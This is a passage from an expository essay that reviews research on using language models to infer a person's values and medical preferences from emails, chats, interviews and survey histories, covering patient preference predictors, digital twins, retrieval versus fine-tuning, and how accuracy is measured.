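Readers also differ about which values a message expresses. Epstein and colleagues asked 1,079 Americans to rate how strongly social media posts expressed each of the 19 values. Across 5,211 posts, the average correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.201, even though all the raters had passed a short training exercise. The average correlation between a person's ratings and those of GPT-4o, an off-the-shelf language model, was 0.165. The measure is strict, because most posts express few values and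 a small change in one rating can reorder the rest. The raters were also judging strangers from single posts, and relatives who knew the writer would probably agree more often.

The disagreements were partly related to the raters' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including independence, how strongly a rater held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. A daughter who values her own independence may therefore see it throughout her mother's emails, while her brother sees little of it in the same emails.

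Epstein and colleagues did better by training a model further on the posts that people had agreed about most, which raised its average correlation with individual raters to 0.294. They then adjusted its ratings to each reader, using the reader's answers to 25 test questions, which raised the correlation to 0.334. This adjustment makes the model better at predicting what a particular reader will see, but does not show which reader has understood the writer.

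### A month of talking to a chatbot

Yun and colleagues used conversations with a chatbot instead of with friends and family. Over several weeks, twenty people with an average age of 23 each sent about 159 messages to "Day", a chatbot that posed as a human friend. Day's instructions told it to be curious about its friend but did not mention values. The participants also filled in the 57-item questionnaire.

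The researchers then had a language model answer five questions in each participant's voice. Two were about the duties of the wealthy and about community versus individual freedom. Participants had written the other three themselves, as questions they would ask a possible friend. The model wrote four versions of each answer, based on the participant's chats, their questionnaire scores, a random set of scores, or views opposite to theirs. Without knowing which was which, participants rated how much each answer was "like me" from 1 to 6. Here are the average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 100 per cent:

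| Basis of the answer | Average "like me" rating |
|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 77% |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 73% |
| Random scores | 51% |
| Opposite views | 35% |

The 77 per cent is an average rating, not the share of people who recognized themselves. The right comparison is with the random answers, which scored 51 per cent with no information about the person. The chats' four-point lead over the questionnaire is small for a study of 20 people, so weeks of conversation may have added little to the questionnaire's 19 numbers. The chats clearly helped with tone and detail. One participant found an answer personal because it mentioned national parks and her fear of heights. But the ratings mix style with substance, so an answer that sounded like someone could score well even if it misstated their opinion.

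Yun and colleagues also had a model read each person's chats and fill in the questionnaire as that person. The model gave the participant's exact answer 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. Results varied widely between values, as this selection shows. The last column gives agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

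| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Benevolence (caring) | 47.6% | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Self-direction (thought) | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Security (society) | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Power (wealth) | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |

Close guesses can be misleading. For self-direction of thought, the model came within a point three-quarters of the time but was barely better than chance at telling participants apart. Most of them probably said that forming their own opinions mattered a lot, so a high guess was nearly right for everyone. More broadly, according to *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (Schwartz, 2012), individuals differ substantially, but most societies rank the values in a similar order on average. A model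 with no information about a person might therefore describe their values fairly well by describing the average person's.

The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition and power, a bias that Yun and colleagues think it probably inherited from its training data. If a devout woman in a hospital believed that only God could take a life, the model might make her look more independent and less religious than she was, and both errors could count against keeping her alive.

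Gaps in the messages also caused problems here. One man rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never discussed it. Another rated caring for nature 6, but the model gave it a 2, although he thought his talk of meditation should have been a clue. A third had mentioned a cheap kebab, which the model treated as evidence that he did not care about being rich.

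### Recognizing oneself and correcting the profile

When the man with the low security rating read the model's explanation, he began to agree with it: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given in to a fluent argument, since a person can want national security without thinking about it.

Recognizing oneself in a profile is weaker evidence of its accuracy than a correct prediction. Reading a profile can influence how someone remembers their own views before they judge it. A profile can also feel accurate because it would fit almost anyone, as horoscopes do. Some of Yun's participants gave the random answers middling scores because they were pleasant and general, and one man gave the top score both to an answer based on his chats and to one written to oppose his views. A prediction made before the person answers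 cannot influence their answer, and it can turn out to be plainly wrong. For this reason, the 71.2 per cent in the Value Faces study is better evidence than a participant's approval. Researchers have run stricter tests by predicting people's questionnaire answers and choices.

People's own answers contain mistakes as well. In a blind comparison, a quarter of Yun's participants thought the chart inferred from their chats represented them better than the one from their own questionnaire, and one realized she had misread some of the questions. When a person disagrees with their profile, talking it through with them can sometimes show why.

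Participants in the Value Faces study opened the conversations behind their scores. One found that his low universalism score with his mother came from a joke that the model had treated as serious. Another explained that he and a close friend showed affection by teasing, and that their friendship would be better if they were "less benevolent towards each other". He read his rising benevolence score as a sign that they had become more formal. Koo and colleagues suggest that a later version could let users correct such ratings.

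A dead person cannot correct their profile, and their children may not know that a message was a joke. The recipient might know, so it would be worth asking them before relying on the score. It would be better still for the owner to check the profile while they are alive and keep their corrections with it. Because explanations can sway people, the owner should record their own ratings before seeing the model's. Yun and colleagues similarly propose that chatbots could ask users what they think before offering an interpretation.

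## Quoting the record or generating an answer from it

Participants in the Value Faces study could open the conversation behind a strange score and see whether the model had misread a joke. A family can make the same check only if the system keeps a link between its answer and the record. In the case of the woman with the feeding tube and twenty years of email, her children can check less as the software does more of the interpreting. The software could show them the emails that bear on the question, give those emails to a language model and ask for an answer, or fine-tune a model on the whole archive and ask that model.

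### Showing the passages

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, proposes a search tool called the Patient Preference Retriever. A clinician types a question, and the tool returns the patient's own words with the date, the recipient and a link to the original. Her invented patient, Alice, is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed and brain-damaged if she survived. The sample results include a 2021 email to Alice's sister as evidence against life support ("I wouldn't want to live hooked up to machines") and a message to her partner during an illness scare as evidence for it ("I don't want to leave my children alone").

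Keywords would not be enough for such a search, since Mrs P's line about the pillow mentions neither feeding nor treatment. Marchegiani suggests vector search. The software splits the archive into short chunks and labels each with its date and source. An embedding model turns every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for chunks with similar meanings. A language model rewrites the clinician's question as two opposite statements, "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and the same sentence with "do not want". The software converts both statements into vectors and collects the chunks whose vectors are closest to each as the evidence for and against.

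The last step is weak, because the two statements differ only by a negation and search software often misses negations. *NevIR* (2023) tested this with pairs of documents that were identical except for a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked". Each pair came with two queries, one matching each document, and a system passed only if it ranked the right document first both times. Guessing would pass a quarter of the pairs, and most systems did no better. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer systems. Language models that read and reordered the results did best, though still worse than people. So Alice's tool might find the right messages but file some of them under the wrong statement. Her family would notice if they read the messages and not just the headings.

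Users would be less likely to notice a message that the search had missed. Marchegiani proposes warning them that the results may be incomplete, which is honest but does not identify what is missing. A message quoted on its own can also lose its tone, though a link to the whole exchange helps.

The retriever quotes word for word, but it also interprets the evidence by sorting it under headings. The sample results list Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might refuse life support, and her remark that faith is a big part of who she is as a sign that she might want it. Plenty of registered donors would want every chance of recovery. But the family can see the evidence and disagree with the heading it was placed under.

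That openness can compromise privacy, because a search for the person's views on life support could also reveal an affair or a friend's secrets. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person with a duty of confidentiality could read the results first.

### Giving the passages to a model

A language model that writes an answer from passages in its prompt is given their dates and recipients only if the software includes them. A summary loses more than a set of passages does, because a line such as "she hated depending on people" could condense forty letters or one bitter joke. The family needs to see what went into the prompt to tell whether the answer is a sound inference from it.

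If an archive fits into a prompt, the model can be given all of it without a search. Marchegiani argues that a single interview fits but that years of personal records would probably exceed the limits of current models. By late 2026 this is only partly true. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specification sets the maximum input at 922,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words, so the limit is roughly 550,000 to 740,000 words. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a context window of a million tokens, and AI Toolbox (2026) gives about the same for Google's Gemini 4 models.

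Suppose the woman wrote 1,000 emails a year, averaging 100 words each. Three years of them, the period that Q searched, would come to between 375,000 and 500,000 tokens, which fits easily in one prompt. All twenty years would come to between 2.5 and 3.3 million, which is too much for one prompt, but software could process them in three or four batches and combine the results. At $8 per million input tokens, the rate in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* price list, reading the whole archive once would cost between $20 and $27. Her photographs, recordings and other people's replies would add a great deal, but the length of a person's own writing now mostly adds processing time and a small expense.

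A model may use a text poorly even when all of it fits in the prompt. *Long Context, Less Focus* (2026) gave models background about a user and a deliberately vague request. As the background grew from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, every model became worse at working out what the user wanted, and the smaller ones deteriorated soonest. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) compared ways of helping models follow a user's preferences in contexts of 142,000 and 247,000 tokens. Retrieving the relevant passages helped most when the context was longer than the model could search reliably. With shorter contexts, a reminder in the prompt worked about as well. Newer models may handle long contexts better, but a family would still have reason to want retrieval, because ten emails are easier to check than twenty thousand.

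### Fine-tuning a model on the archive

A model fine-tuned on the archive tends to produce text like the patient's, with her phrases and possibly her opinions. Marchegiani objects that training removes the context of a remark, such as whom the patient was addressing, when, and whether she was joking. A developer could preserve the date and recipient by including them in every training example, but a reader still couldn't trace an answer to the email behind it. According to Marchegiani, the methods for tracing an output to its training data either need too much computing power or work badly when the model paraphrases. A mistake would therefore go unnoticed unless someone who knew the patient happened to contradict it.

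In Marchegiani's example, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this view in messages and posts. Recently she told a close friend that she was having doubts, but she kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. A fine-tuned model would probably reproduce the view that appeared most often in its training data. Earp and colleagues' proposal to train longer on the more important records would not help, because both sets of messages are recent private conversations with people close to her. Marchegiani also asks why developers who already know which messages matter most would not simply read those. The retriever would show both views and who had heard each one, but her family would then learn what she had hidden from them.

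Marchegiani also thinks a fine-tuned model would almost certainly be less accurate than one with the person's words in its prompt. The evidence on this is mixed. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested how well models could predict individuals' decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. Putting 20 of a person's earlier decisions into the prompt barely improved the language models' predictions. A small neural network, trained separately for each person on the same 20 decisions, was right 82 per cent of the time. However, that network could learn only from choices in a fixed format, not from free text such as emails.

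In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, reproduced political preferences better than a version using retrieval. This result gives little guidance on one woman's email, because the retrieval version received a summary of the proposals of each participant's favourite candidate, Lula or Bolsonaro, rather than the participant's own words. The comparison also measured how well each method reproduced the preferences of all the participants together.

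Fine-tuned models may not last as long as their owners need them. GPT-6 Astra does not support fine-tuning. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had not used it before, and existing fine-tuned models will run only until the company retires their base models. If someone had such a model made at sixty, it might no longer run when she fell ill at seventy, though her emails would still be readable. Her family or hospital could avoid this problem by running a model with openly available weights on their own computer.

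### The wording of the question

In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin emphasizes a weakness in both ways of generating an answer. Changes to a prompt that don't affect its content, such as its politeness or punctuation, can alter a language model's answer. He cites research in which models were more likely to give inaccurate information when the question suggested that the user was uneducated. If the woman's son types carelessly and her daughter writes formally, they could get different answers about their mother.

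Earp and colleagues reply that people are sensitive to wording too, and that developers can test many versions of a question and combine the answers. People are swayed by whether a question mentions "starving" or "letting go", but probably not by a missing comma. Testing is also difficult because, as Sharadin points out, fine-tuning can change which prompts work. A wording that researchers checked on one patient's model might therefore fail on another's.

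A sensible precaution would be to ask the model the same question in twenty wordings and show the family how the answers divide. A split of twelve to eight would warn them that the answer is unstable. Agreement across all twenty would show that the answer is stable but not that it is accurate, because a model can consistently repeat a stereotype. A retriever's results also vary with the wording of the search, but the text of each email it returns stays the same.

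Sharadin's more basic doubt is that training a model to predict the next token gives no reason to expect it to predict medical preferences. Atmospheric models also make predictions, he says, and nobody would expect more data to make them good at predicting those preferences. The comparison goes too far, because emails, unlike air pressure data, contain evidence about what people want. But he is right that a model can become very good at writing like someone without becoming equally good at making the choices they would make.

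### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani uses that gap between style and choice to argue against the personalized predictor, or P4, that Earp and colleagues proposed. If the archive contains statements relevant to the decision, a generated answer is unnecessary. Suppose that a month before the crash, while discussing a right-to-die case at length, Alice messaged a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and "hooked to a machine". A model might correctly answer that Alice would refuse life support, but her family would learn more by reading the message itself, including how recent and how serious it was.

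Suppose that Alice never wrote about illness, religion or anything else that bears on the decision. The model will still produce an answer, based on the population prior. Marchegiani imagines a model that has picked up a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. Such a model might be right about Alice, but not because of anything she valued. Worse, it might answer in her voice, with something like "please just let me go", and her family could take the familiar style as a sign that the answer reflected her wishes. A neutral tone would make the answer less upsetting and less misleading, but there would be no more evidence for it.

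The danger Marchegiani describes when an archive contains no evidence is serious, and developers should at least let the system decline to answer. Her argument about archives with good evidence is less convincing, because people's remarks rarely match the situation that arises. Someone who dreads "machines" may mean a ventilator and have no view on a feeding tube, so somebody has to reason from one to the other. Marchegiani leaves this to relatives and doctors, but relatives often predict wrongly, and a model with the same emails might do better or worse. She accepts that this is an empirical question, and thinks a P4 should have to outperform both the retriever and unaided relatives by a significant margin to make up for being so opaque.

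### Many weak clues

Many archives probably contain neither a clear statement nor complete silence, but a number of remarks that each bear slightly on the question. Bayes' rule shows how such clues should add up. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the clue if the person would refuse the treatment, divided by the probability of finding it if they would accept. Suppose 60 per cent of people like the woman would refuse a feeding tube in her condition. The odds of refusal are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. If her children find an email that someone who would refuse is four times as likely to have written, the odds become 1.5 × 4 = 6, which is a probability of 6/7, or about 86 per cent. If the email was probably a joke, the ratio might be only 1.2, which gives odds of 1.8 and a probability of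 about 64 per cent. All these numbers, and those for the weaker clues in the table, are invented.

| What the archive adds | Likelihood ratio | Odds of refusal | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| An email that was probably a joke | 1.2 | 1.8 | 64% |
| A serious email | 4 | 6 | 86% |
| Five weak clues, independent of one another | 1.3 each, 3.7 together | 5.6 | 85% |
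| Five weak clues that all reflect one bad week | 1.3 together | 1.95 | 66% |

The weak clues might be that she came home miserable from visits to a nursing home, or stopped taking a drug because it made her drowsy. None of them mentions life support, so a search for statements about it could miss them, and a relative who did see them might dismiss each one as trivial. But five independent clues of this kind together are almost as strong evidence as the serious email. The dilemma leaves out this case, in which a model that has read the whole archive could add something that quotations alone would not.

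But the model could also get this calculation badly wrong. If all five remarks date from one miserable week, they are closer to one clue than five, and fine-tuning tends to lose the dates that would show this. Nobody has measured how often people who would refuse and people who would accept complain about nursing homes, so any ratio is a judgement. A language model's answer doesn't normally include the ratios it has in effect used, either. "She would refuse" could mean 64 per cent or 86, and at 64 nearly all of the confidence comes from other people's preferences. A more useful answer would give the starting figure, list the clues and estimate how far each one moved it, so that her children could object to any of them. Marchegiani could still reply that an answer based partly on other people's preferences fails to respect the patient's autonomy, however accurate it is.

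### A reason that people can check

Earp and colleagues give an example of a system that cites evidence for its answer. Asked why a patient called John would not want to stay alive if he could no longer communicate with his family, the system might cite an email he wrote on 6 June 1990. It was to his friend Jack, whose father had lost the ability to communicate because of a stroke. John wrote that this made him sad and that he would never want anyone to prolong his own life in such a condition. Earp and colleagues call this a relevant but not decisive reason, to weigh with everything else that people know about John.

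His family could open the email and see whether he went on to say something different. They could ask Jack whether John was stating a settled view or trying to comfort a friend. They might also think that a remark from 1990 counts for less if John later nursed a wife who could not speak and thought her life was worth living. The answers would help them judge whether the likelihood ratio is closer to 4 or to 1.2.

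The National University of Singapore's P4 project is developing a version that learns from a person's responses to structured scenarios. According to the project's page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, it shows which values lie behind each recommendation and points out inconsistencies. Marchegiani would rather spend the time those scenarios take on helping the person complete an advance directive. Someone who is already unconscious can do neither, so the family has only the archive.

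The reason a model gives for its answer may sound convincing and still be false. A fine-tuned model could describe an email to Jack that John never sent, so the software should retrieve the message and display it beside the answer. Even a genuine email may have had little effect on the answer that cites it. One way to check is to remove the email and ask again. If the model still answers that John would refuse, something else was enough to produce that answer, perhaps another email or the population prior. This test takes a few minutes when the emails are in the prompt, but with a fine-tuned model it requires retraining without that email.

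## How accurately models reproduce particular people

An answer based on a genuine email may still be wrong, and John can no longer say whether it is. Researchers measure accuracy by building digital twins of living people. They give a model some information about a person, have it predict answers that were withheld from it, and compare those predictions with the person's own answers. Some published scores are above 85 per cent. But a model given no information about the person can also score well on many surveys.

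### Accuracy and correlation

Suppose 75 out of 100 people answer yes to a question. A model that always predicts yes is right about 75 people, but its predictions have no correlation with the differences between people. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions follow those differences perfectly, and 0 means they do not follow them at all.

A second model tries to pick out the people who say no. It names 25 people and is right about 10 of them:

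| | Model predicts yes | Model predicts no |
|---|---|---|
| 75 people who say yes | 60 | 15 |
| 25 people who say no | 15 | 10 |

This model is right about only 70 of the 100 people, but its predictions contain some weak evidence about individuals. Their correlation with the actual answers is 0.20. The model predicts no for 40 per cent of the people who say no and 20 per cent of those who say yes, a likelihood ratio of 2. Of the people it predicts will say no, 40 per cent do, compared with 25 per cent of the whole group, so most of its no predictions are still wrong.

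Researchers also use the word "accuracy" for two different things. One is the share of questions on which the model picks exactly the answer the person gave. The other, for rating scales, is how close the model came:

closeness = 1 − (distance between the two answers / length of the scale)

If someone rates something 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the model predicts 3, the model scores 0 for exact matches but 0.75 for closeness, which is 1 minus the error divided by the largest possible gap (1 − 1/4). Even random answers score fairly high on closeness, because few of them land at the opposite end of the scale from the person's answer. A closeness of 75 per cent is therefore a much weaker result than getting 75 per cent of answers exactly right.

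People do not always give the same answers twice, so some researchers ask them the same questions again two weeks later. Normalized accuracy is the model's agreement with the person divided by the person's agreement with themselves. If a model matches 60 per cent of a woman's answers and she repeats 80 per cent of them, its normalized accuracy is 60/80, or 75 per cent. This measure is fairer than expecting a model to predict answers that the woman would not repeat. But the division raises every score, including the score of a model that uses no information about her.

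### Two-hour interviews

The best-known digital twins come from interviews with 1,052 American adults. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours. It first asked for their life story, then moved on to subjects such as race and experiences of arrest, and a typical interview included about 80 follow-up questions. The participants then took the General Social Survey, which covers politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, along with a personality test, and played some games for money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test and games.

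To make a twin, the researchers put the interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told it to answer as that person. They dropped survey questions that nearly repeated an interview question. Their early, widely known result with GPT-4o was a normalized accuracy of about 85 per cent. They later repeated the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compared several kinds of information about the same people. The table gives the new results for the General Social Survey. Its last column shows how far each score moves from the score for the most common answer towards the person's own consistency.

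| What the model received | Exact answers | Normalized accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model: the most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics, such as age, race and party | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
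| No model: the person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A normalized accuracy of 87 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everybody the same answer scores 75. The interview still produced a substantial gain, closing half of the remaining gap, while demographics closed almost none of it. The twins built from interviews and surveys were also recognizably individual. Their answers matched those of the person they represented 73 per cent of the time, and those of a model with no information about anyone 64 per cent of the time. Twins built from demographics matched the person 61 per cent of the time and the uninformed model 75 per cent.

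The gain came mostly from what people told the interviewer. When Park and colleagues replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary, which removed the person's way of talking, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. When they deleted a random 80 per cent of the transcript, accuracy fell to 67.1 per cent. They estimate that participants stated the answer to about one test question in ten during the interview and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. An archive of emails would help in the same way if its owner happened to write about the right subjects, but nobody was there to ask follow-up questions.

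The best score in the study, 75.2 per cent, came from a smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on other participants' interviews and answers to the same questions. That method works only if hundreds of other people have already answered the question at issue. Three members of the team founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, after they had designed the study and collected its data.

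### Survey histories

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave twins a harder test, using an existing set of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, finances and habits. An earlier study of these twins had reported a normalized accuracy of 88 per cent, but had not tested how accurate they would be with demographics alone. Peng and colleagues invited the participants back for 19 new studies, on topics from hiring by algorithm to sharing misinformation, and compared 164 outcomes with the twins' predictions. Most of the twins ran on GPT-4.1.

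| What the model received | Closeness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A twin built from hundreds of answers about a person was not measurably closer to that person than one built from 14 demographic facts. The answers raised the correlation, but only to about 0.20, the same as in the example of the 100 people.

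Correlation can rise without predictions getting any closer to people's actual answers. Peng and colleagues explain this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. From demographics, the model might predict 3 for both. With their full histories, it might predict 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order but leaves each prediction one point off. The correct order is useful to a researcher who wants to know which customers are more likely to buy something, but less useful to a family who need to know what their mother would have said.

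The twins' answers also varied less than the participants' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to represent. The twins gave too much weight to the population prior relative to the personal history. This matters little for people with ordinary opinions, but a twin of someone with unusual opinions will tend to make them sound more ordinary.

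The twins were most accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. They did worse on questions where one answer is more socially respectable, apparently because they tended to give that answer. In Park and colleagues' study, adding interviews and surveys narrowed most of the differences in accuracy between groups. But the difference by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points, which is worrying for anyone who wants to predict a devout patient's wishes.

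It is unclear whether better models would reproduce people more accurately. Peng's team tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1, whose best correlation was 0.232. Park's team had more success with Claude Opus 5.5. With demographics alone, the spread of its answers was 70 per cent of the participants' own, and with interviews and surveys it was 87 per cent. But Park's test questions were also closer to the information the model had received, so comparing the two studies does not show how much of the improvement came from the model.

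Accuracy probably depends a good deal on how similar the test questions are to those in the person's record. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used models with openly available weights to make twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey not designed for this purpose. The twins reached a closeness of 78.8 per cent and a correlation of 0.590, three times the correlation Peng's team found. The 183 test questions came from the same panel as the rest of each person's record. The panel asks about work, family, household equipment and how people spend their time, and answers on these subjects often follow from one another. For example, someone who has reported a long commute and two small children is unlikely to report much leisure.

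Kinzinger and Hartmann also found that a record of the person's actual questions and answers worked better than a written summary for every model they tried. Park's summaries kept the individual facts, which may be why they lost so little accuracy. Including more questions helped, but after the most informative three-quarters, the rest added little and took much more processing.

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, got better results by discarding nearly all of each person's survey history. They used the same histories as Peng's team to predict whether people would buy particular products, such as a box of 30 juice pouches for $9.43. The participants had answered these questions twice and gave the same answer 85 per cent of the time. With the whole history in its prompt, a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, correctly predicted 57 per cent of answers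 in one round and 56 per cent in the other, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The full-sized GPT-5.4 was not reliably better.

The researchers then used software to identify which answers mattered, testing possible selections on 20 other participants whose purchases were known. The software selected seven questions, four about restraint in spending and three about a taste for unusual brands, and produced rules for when each should count. With only this evidence, the small model's accuracy rose to 62 and 63 per cent. This supports finding the relevant passages in an archive before asking a model to interpret them. But families would have to choose those passages by judgement, because they have no set of known choices to test them on.

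### Posts, messages and books

Unlike interviews and surveys, which ask people about themselves, a personal archive is mostly text that people wrote for other reasons. There is less evidence on how accurately models reproduce someone from such text, and the results are less encouraging.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral the Facebook posts of 125 people and had each model fill in a 60-question personality test as each person. The test scores five traits, including openness to new experience and agreeableness, from 1 to 5. The researchers also ran the models without posts to see what scores they would give a stranger. All four models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the researchers say newer ones may do better.

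The posts helped with some traits and some models, but not consistently. On openness, GPT-4's average error fell from 0.58 points without the posts to 0.50 with them, but Gemma and Llama had an error of only 0.47 without any posts. Most participants were fairly open, so a high guess was usually nearly right. Di Cursi and colleagues found that GPT-4's error with the posts was much larger than average for the least open quarter of participants, at about 1.1 points, against 0.2 for the most open quarter.

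Adding more of a person's posts did not reliably help either, even for the six people who had written the most. But the posts came to only about 870 words per person, and the woman with twenty years of email would have left about two million, so this study is weak evidence about an archive like hers. Length may not be the main problem, though. A random fifth of one of Park's interviews, about 1,300 words, gave most of the full interview's improvement over demographics alone. The two studies used different models and tests, but a page or two of answers to good questions probably reveals more about a person than the same amount of small talk.

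Two studies used archives closer in size to hers. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used more than 72,000 of one volunteer's private messages, spanning about ten years. They built several imitations of the volunteer with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using fine-tuning, retrieval, or both. The volunteer answered 60 questions, half everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences. Seven friends and five strangers then ranked the real and imitated replies by how likely each was to be the volunteer's.

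The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation. The strangers, who had only a short profile to judge by, preferred some imitations to the real reply. An imitation that convinces strangers may therefore be a poor likeness, and as time passes, fewer of the people who read a dead person's words will have known that person.

Combining fine-tuning with retrieval worked best. Fine-tuning mainly helped the imitation sound like the volunteer in everyday chat, while retrieval helped more with opinions. In one example, the three versions drew on the same ten years of messages but gave different answers about films. The fine-tuned model's answer favored mysteries and science fiction, the retrieval version's favored action and fantasy such as *The Lord of the Rings*, and the combined version's mostly favored science fiction.

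Guo and colleagues also varied how far back the archive went. The imitation improved as the archive was extended to about eight years, then levelled off and dipped slightly, perhaps because the oldest messages no longer resembled the volunteer. But they measured this by how many words the imitation shared with the real replies, so the pattern may reflect changes in the volunteer's vocabulary more than changes in opinion.

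*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested an imitation that judges could talk to. The researchers built a system on ten years of one team member's messages, and that person's friends and colleagues chatted for up to ten minutes with two hidden partners. When the partners were the team member and the system, the judges picked out the team member in 13 of 20 rounds. When they were the system and a friend pretending to be the team member, the judges took the system for the team member in 7 of 10. Neither result is distinguishable from guessing, but that proves little with so few rounds, since 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43 to 82 per cent. The conversations were about invented emergencies, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules discouraged personal questions, so the game tested the team member's manner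 and general approach more than their values.

In an older experiment, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, on the published works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett (*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*). They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without choosing the best ones. Experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick his answer out of the five and succeeded 51 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 20 per cent, and the researchers had expected 80 per cent. Readers of a philosophy blog scored 48 per cent, and people without that background did little better than chance.

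This was a striking result for such an early model, and Dennett was an unusually favourable subject, since he had spent decades explaining his opinions in print. But this test, like Guo's and Wellyanto's, measures whether people find an imitation convincing. An expert may choose a fluent paragraph on free will that Dennett would have rejected. Park's and Peng's tests measure whether the imitation gives the same answers as the person.

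None of these studies used a diary or a complete email account, but researchers have begun to work on device logs. *Creating general user models from computer use* (2025), which Park and colleagues cite, suggests that a model with a record of someone's everyday computer use can predict their later behaviour accurately and estimate how likely each prediction is to be right. *LogToPersona* (2026) introduces a benchmark for inferring mostly routine facts about a person, such as their occupation, commute and spending habits, from their phone activity.

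Another approach is to improve the model before giving it any one person's records. Ye, Huo and colleagues found that general language models often misrepresent individuals, so they trained a model called Chiron on records of 288,307 people (*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, 2026). In their tests, Chiron's estimates of psychological traits agreed better with people's own reports than those of general language models did. A model like this could start with better assumptions about people in general, but it would still need evidence about the particular person.

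### Choices that cost something

Most of the questions in these studies are about people's opinions. But someone who represents a patient or a dead parent usually has to predict what that person would do, and models predict choices less accurately than opinions.

Park and colleagues had participants play five games in which their decisions could earn them up to $10. In one, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with another person. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions from demographics were off by 0.27. Predictions from the interview and survey together were off by 0.29, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). The two-hour interview greatly improved predictions of people's opinions, but it didn't improve predictions of how they treated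 others when money was involved.

The errors arose partly because the models played too rationally, making choices closer than people did to those that would earn the most. Park and colleagues also suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and what values they profess, but not how those values affect their behaviour when they have something to lose. An archive would have the same problem. A man may praise generosity sincerely and often in his letters without saying how much he gave away, though his bank statements might show it.

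Models also tend to converge on a standard answer when making moral choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, people and language models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependants. About 17 per cent of the human choices went against the majority. For eight language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure ranged from 0.2 to 6 per cent. The models also seldom chose to toss a coin when the researchers offered that option, though people often find such cases hard to decide. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions brought the models closer to people in general, but they remained too decisive.

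Because the models lean so strongly towards the majority, it is less surprising that giving them 20 of a person's own decisions barely helped. The small network that did better had 20 examples of the same kind of decision, whereas most people face a decision about a parent's care or their own life support only once or twice.

### New questions, years later

The woman's children want to use records that may have ended years earlier to work out what she would choose in a situation she never faced, with her life at stake. No study here tests that combination, and the results closest to each part of it are among the weakest.

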